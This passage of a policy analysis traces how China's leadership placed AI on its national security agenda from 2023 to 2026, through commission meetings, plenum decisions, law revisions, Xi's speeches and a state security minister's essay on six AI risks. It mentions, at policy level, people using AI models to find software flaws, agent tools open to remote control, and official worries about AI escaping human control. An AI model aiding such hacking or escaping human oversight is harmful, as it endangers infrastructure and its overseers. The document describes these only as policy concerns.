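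### The commission's meeting of May 2023

The Central National Security Commission held its first meeting of the new Party term on 30 May 2023. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), the commission told officials in a single sentence to protect political security and to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence".

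Nearly everything around that phrase came from the 2022 chapter. Xi called for faster modernization of the national security system and capacity, and for a new security architecture to protect the new pattern of development. The commission also wanted faster progress on risk monitoring and early warning, one of the five systems Xi had listed in 2022, and adopted a document on the subject. The addition was AI, although the Politburo had already named it a security field in November 2021.

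The wording directs Party and state bodies, but Xinhua did not report what the early-warning document requires of them. The commission also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios", without connecting these to AI. Bishop thought the meeting showed security taking priority over economics.

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies imposed duties on companies through interim measures on generative AI. Providers whose public services can sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and no provider may generate content that incites subversion. The agencies based these rules on the laws covering cybersecurity, data and personal information, and had published a draft in April, before the commission met.

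In October 2023, China published the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a set of non-binding principles for other governments, on 中国网信网, the website of its internet regulator. The initiative warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and calls on all countries to put equal emphasis on development and security, a pairing Xi had used since 2014.

### AI as a matter of public safety

In its Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the Central Committee went further and called for a new institution, a 人工智能安全监管制度, which the official English translates as "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Committee set 2029 as the date for completing the decision's reforms as a whole.

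The AI sentence appears in the decision's part on modernizing the national security system and capacity, under public safety governance, together with disasters, workplace accidents, food, drugs and biosafety. Most of these risks don't involve an adversary, so the placement favours reading *anquan* as "safety" here. The same paragraph also covers cybersecurity, however, so that reading isn't certain. In another part of the decision, on culture and the internet, the Central Committee asked for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI, a request closer to content control.

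Two documents from February 2025 again grouped AI with other public safety risks. The revised National Emergency Response Plan listed AI safety among the risks that government bodies should prepare for. At a Politburo study session on public order at the end of the month, Xi repeated his 2022 instruction to shift public safety governance toward prevention, this time adding AI to the list of tasks, after disaster relief, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. The emergency plan gives departments tasks to improve government readiness, but it does not require developers to test their systems.

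Brian Tse, head of the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, cited the emergency plan in an August 2025 Time magazine article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He argued that Chinese leaders see safety as a precondition for progress in AI, not a constraint on it. The documents support his account of the leadership's stated view, but they are weaker evidence of practice because a list of risks does not show how much money or authority officials have committed to addressing each one.

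### The Politburo's AI session and the documents that followed

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reported that Xi called for development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" and told officials to mobilize resources nationwide, rely on China's own technology and put applications first. He also described AI's risks as unprecedented. To address them, he wanted faster work on laws and ethical rules, as well as systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

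Xi had asked for the same systems in 2022, but for national security in general rather than for one technology. The idea went back at least to the 2019 speech. It was still a general direction, and most of the session was about building AI faster.

The Chinese government's white paper on national security, published in May 2025, devoted a separate section to emerging fields, including AI. The paper explained policy to readers at home and abroad but imposed no duties.

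The revised Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature's standing committee passed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the only national statute in this sequence. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on Xi's AI policy, accurately presents the revision as bringing AI into the country's body of cybersecurity law. However, the article's duties fall on the state, and it sets no test for models and no fine for developers whose models fail. A regulator could base such rules on it.

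The same month, the Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The national security part follows the order of the 2022 chapter, from the security system to social governance. One heading covers capacity in "key areas", a phrase Xi had left undefined. Under it, the Central Committee called for stronger national security capacity in emerging fields: cyber, data, AI, biology, ecology, nuclear, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and low-altitude airspace.

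This is the clearest change from 2022. Five of Xi's ten fields are in the new list, which now includes AI. The Party had left AI out of its list in the Congress report three years earlier.

The proposal directs the government's planning and sets no target for AI under this heading. It also does not signal a turn against the technology. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that Wu Dong, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, told a conference the following month that China would keep giving priority to AI development during the plan.

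### Human control becomes a slogan

In June 2026 a People's Daily article, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), called AI a "key variable" affecting national security. To support this, it quoted Xi on the need to assess AI's potential risks and protect national security, a line he first used at a Politburo session on AI in October 2018.

Xi used stronger language when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. One of his four proposals was to "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability". Xinhua quoted him as saying that AI must always remain under human control, and that measures against loss of control must keep pace with the technology. He again asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also objected to governments that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above other countries'. Chen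 Xiangyang had made a similar complaint in 2023, but about Chinese officials.

Chinese officials treat Xi's phrases as guidance and began using the ones in this speech at once, although a speech at an international conference creates no duties. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration, told reporters that AI posed five kinds of security risk, as 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported. Less than two weeks later the minister of State Security published a list of six risks.

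### Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026

Chen Yixin, who succeeded Chen Wenqing as minister and runs China's main civilian intelligence service, published an essay on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, the internet regulator's journal. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) introduced it with a call to carry out the new five-year plan's reforms for "modernizing the national security system and capacity", which repeats the 2022 heading. Chen set out the holistic approach and Xi's instructions on AI before discussing the dangers. *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), on the finance site JRJ, reproduced his six risks in Chinese.

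Political security comes first. Chen wrote that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). He said hostile forces could use faked audio and video, generated articles and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He called this public-opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.

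The second risk Chen described is hacking, and he named two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that they mark a stage at which AI makes finding software flaws and writing malicious code much faster, so that attack and defence become automated and AI fights AI. He added that some countries and organizations can already find flaws in bulk and link them into a complete attack, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chen gave no example of an attack, and *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

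Martin added context that Chen left out. Chen did not discuss China's own offensive hacking. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to search for vulnerabilities and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. In June, Western intelligence agencies had given a warning much like Chen's. Reports of vulnerabilities had since reached record levels, without a matching rise in attacks.

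Espionage is third on the list. Foreign agencies can use AI to collect and analyse state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chen also blamed Chinese users for entering sensitive material into foreign AI products. He criticized open-source agent tools such as "Lobster", which was popular in the first half of 2026, because outsiders could take remote control of a user's device.

The fourth risk is other countries' lead in the technology. Chen accused unnamed governments of using export controls, blacklists, industry standards and closed-source software to hold rivals back in the name of national security. The fifth is damage to social governance from opaque algorithms, poisoned training data, biased results, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, and laws that lag behind the technology. The last is the use of AI in war. Chen cited the conflict between the United States,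 Israel and Iran, in which he said AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one in intelligence, targeting and decisions.

Most of these risks fit easily into the 2022 chapter, and only the military risk belongs to a different section of the Congress report. The order of the risks fits too, since Guo Shengkun wrote in 2022 that political security leads other kinds of security.

None of the six risks is an AI system escaping human control, though Xi had made human control a theme two months earlier. Chen came closest when he discussed opaque algorithms and automated decisions under social governance. In nearly all the other cases he described, the danger comes from a person or state that uses or withholds AI. An intelligence minister would be expected to focus on such threats, since his job is to look for enemies.

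Chen also asked for a system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives its main parts:

- closer coordination among government departments
- stronger security reviews
- a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning
- more research into AI's basic principles and key technologies, including chips and software
- faster progress on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight

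Coordination, early warning and law were all in the 2022 chapter's heading on the security system. The platform is the most concrete new proposal, but Chen's essay cannot create it and sets no date. If the government built it, the important question would be whether developers had to report to it and how much they had to disclose about unreleased models.

### The refusal to slow down

Chen's essay came out while American technology executives were calling for slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive had done so the day before. Sizov (2026), in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, reported no sign that the timing was coordinated. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, wrote that Beijing dismissed the American calls even as it warned that AI threatened China's political, economic and social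 stability.

The refusal is consistent with what the Party had published since 2022. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen describes innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". His fourth risk is that China will get too little advanced AI, and a pause would increase that risk if American companies stayed ahead during it. Chinese leaders would also have to trust that their rivals had stopped, and Chen expresses little such trust in his essay.

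On 14 September, the day after the essay, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its guidance on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles. The preface describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and models that have begun to improve themselves. It also raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee and control. An appendix covers the risks of AI agents.

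This covers systems that are dangerous before they have damaged anything, a case the 2022 chapter left unclear. But the framework is guidance, not law, as Martin pointed out, and TC260 still calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

The most detailed recent proposal is *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. It appeared in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, on 1 December 2026. Zhang recommends safety requirements at every stage from training data to a model's retirement; adversarial testing, audit logs and human backup for high-risk systems; and entry controls for high-risk uses. He wants companies to bear the main responsibility. Chinese law would need duties like these to apply prevention to AI models as it does to mines and medicines, but for now they are one provincial scholar's suggestions.

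### Why AI rose on the agenda

One explanation is that the 2022 framework made AI's inclusion in the national security agenda inevitable. Xi had given national security its own chapter, told officials to promote it in all their work and left the "key areas" open-ended. Later documents seem to support this explanation because they reuse the chapter's phrases. The commission in 2023, the Central Committee in 2024 and 2025, and Chen in 2026 all placed AI under headings that the chapter had used.

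However, reused phrases are weak evidence of a cause. Party drafters describe any new subject in the existing vocabulary, so they would have fitted AI into these headings whatever had brought it to their attention. The framework explanation also fits poorly with the October 2022 report. Xi had linked AI to national security in 2018 and the Politburo had listed it in 2021, yet the chapter left it out. If the doctrine alone had been enough to raise AI's rank, the 2022 report would have been the obvious time to do so.

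The other explanation is that officials were responding to events, and the timing favours it. Regulators drafted rules for generative AI within five months of ChatGPT's release, before the commission had met. The dangers that officials describe have also changed with the technology. Chen wrote about specific hacking models and a popular agent tool, none of which existed in 2022. Two months earlier, 看看新闻Knews' *锚点｜AI没有暂停键，人类如何守住安全红线？* (2026), a Chinese television report, had presented Mythos's ability to find old software flaws as a breakthrough beyond the industry's expectations. TC260 also cited automated cyberattacks and more capable agents as reasons for revising its framework.

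Events cannot explain everything either. ChatGPT did not start the Party's concern, which was already at least four years old, and the commission did not mention ChatGPT in its published account of its May 2023 meeting. Other governments saw the same products, but not all of them put threats to the ruling party first in their lists of AI risks. That ordering comes from the holistic approach, which dates from 2014.

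Later events probably explain most of AI's rise on the national security agenda. The security doctrine probably explains how officials handled it. They put political security first, used early warning as the standard remedy, and never questioned whether AI should be developed. The 2022 chapter supplied the headings for this policy, but few if any of the AI measures taken in these four years seem to have depended on it.

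The next Congress is due in 2027. If drafting follows the 2022 pattern, Xi will be instructing the report's drafters by the spring. They will have a Central Committee text that names AI as a security field, so omitting AI again would be a much more deliberate choice.
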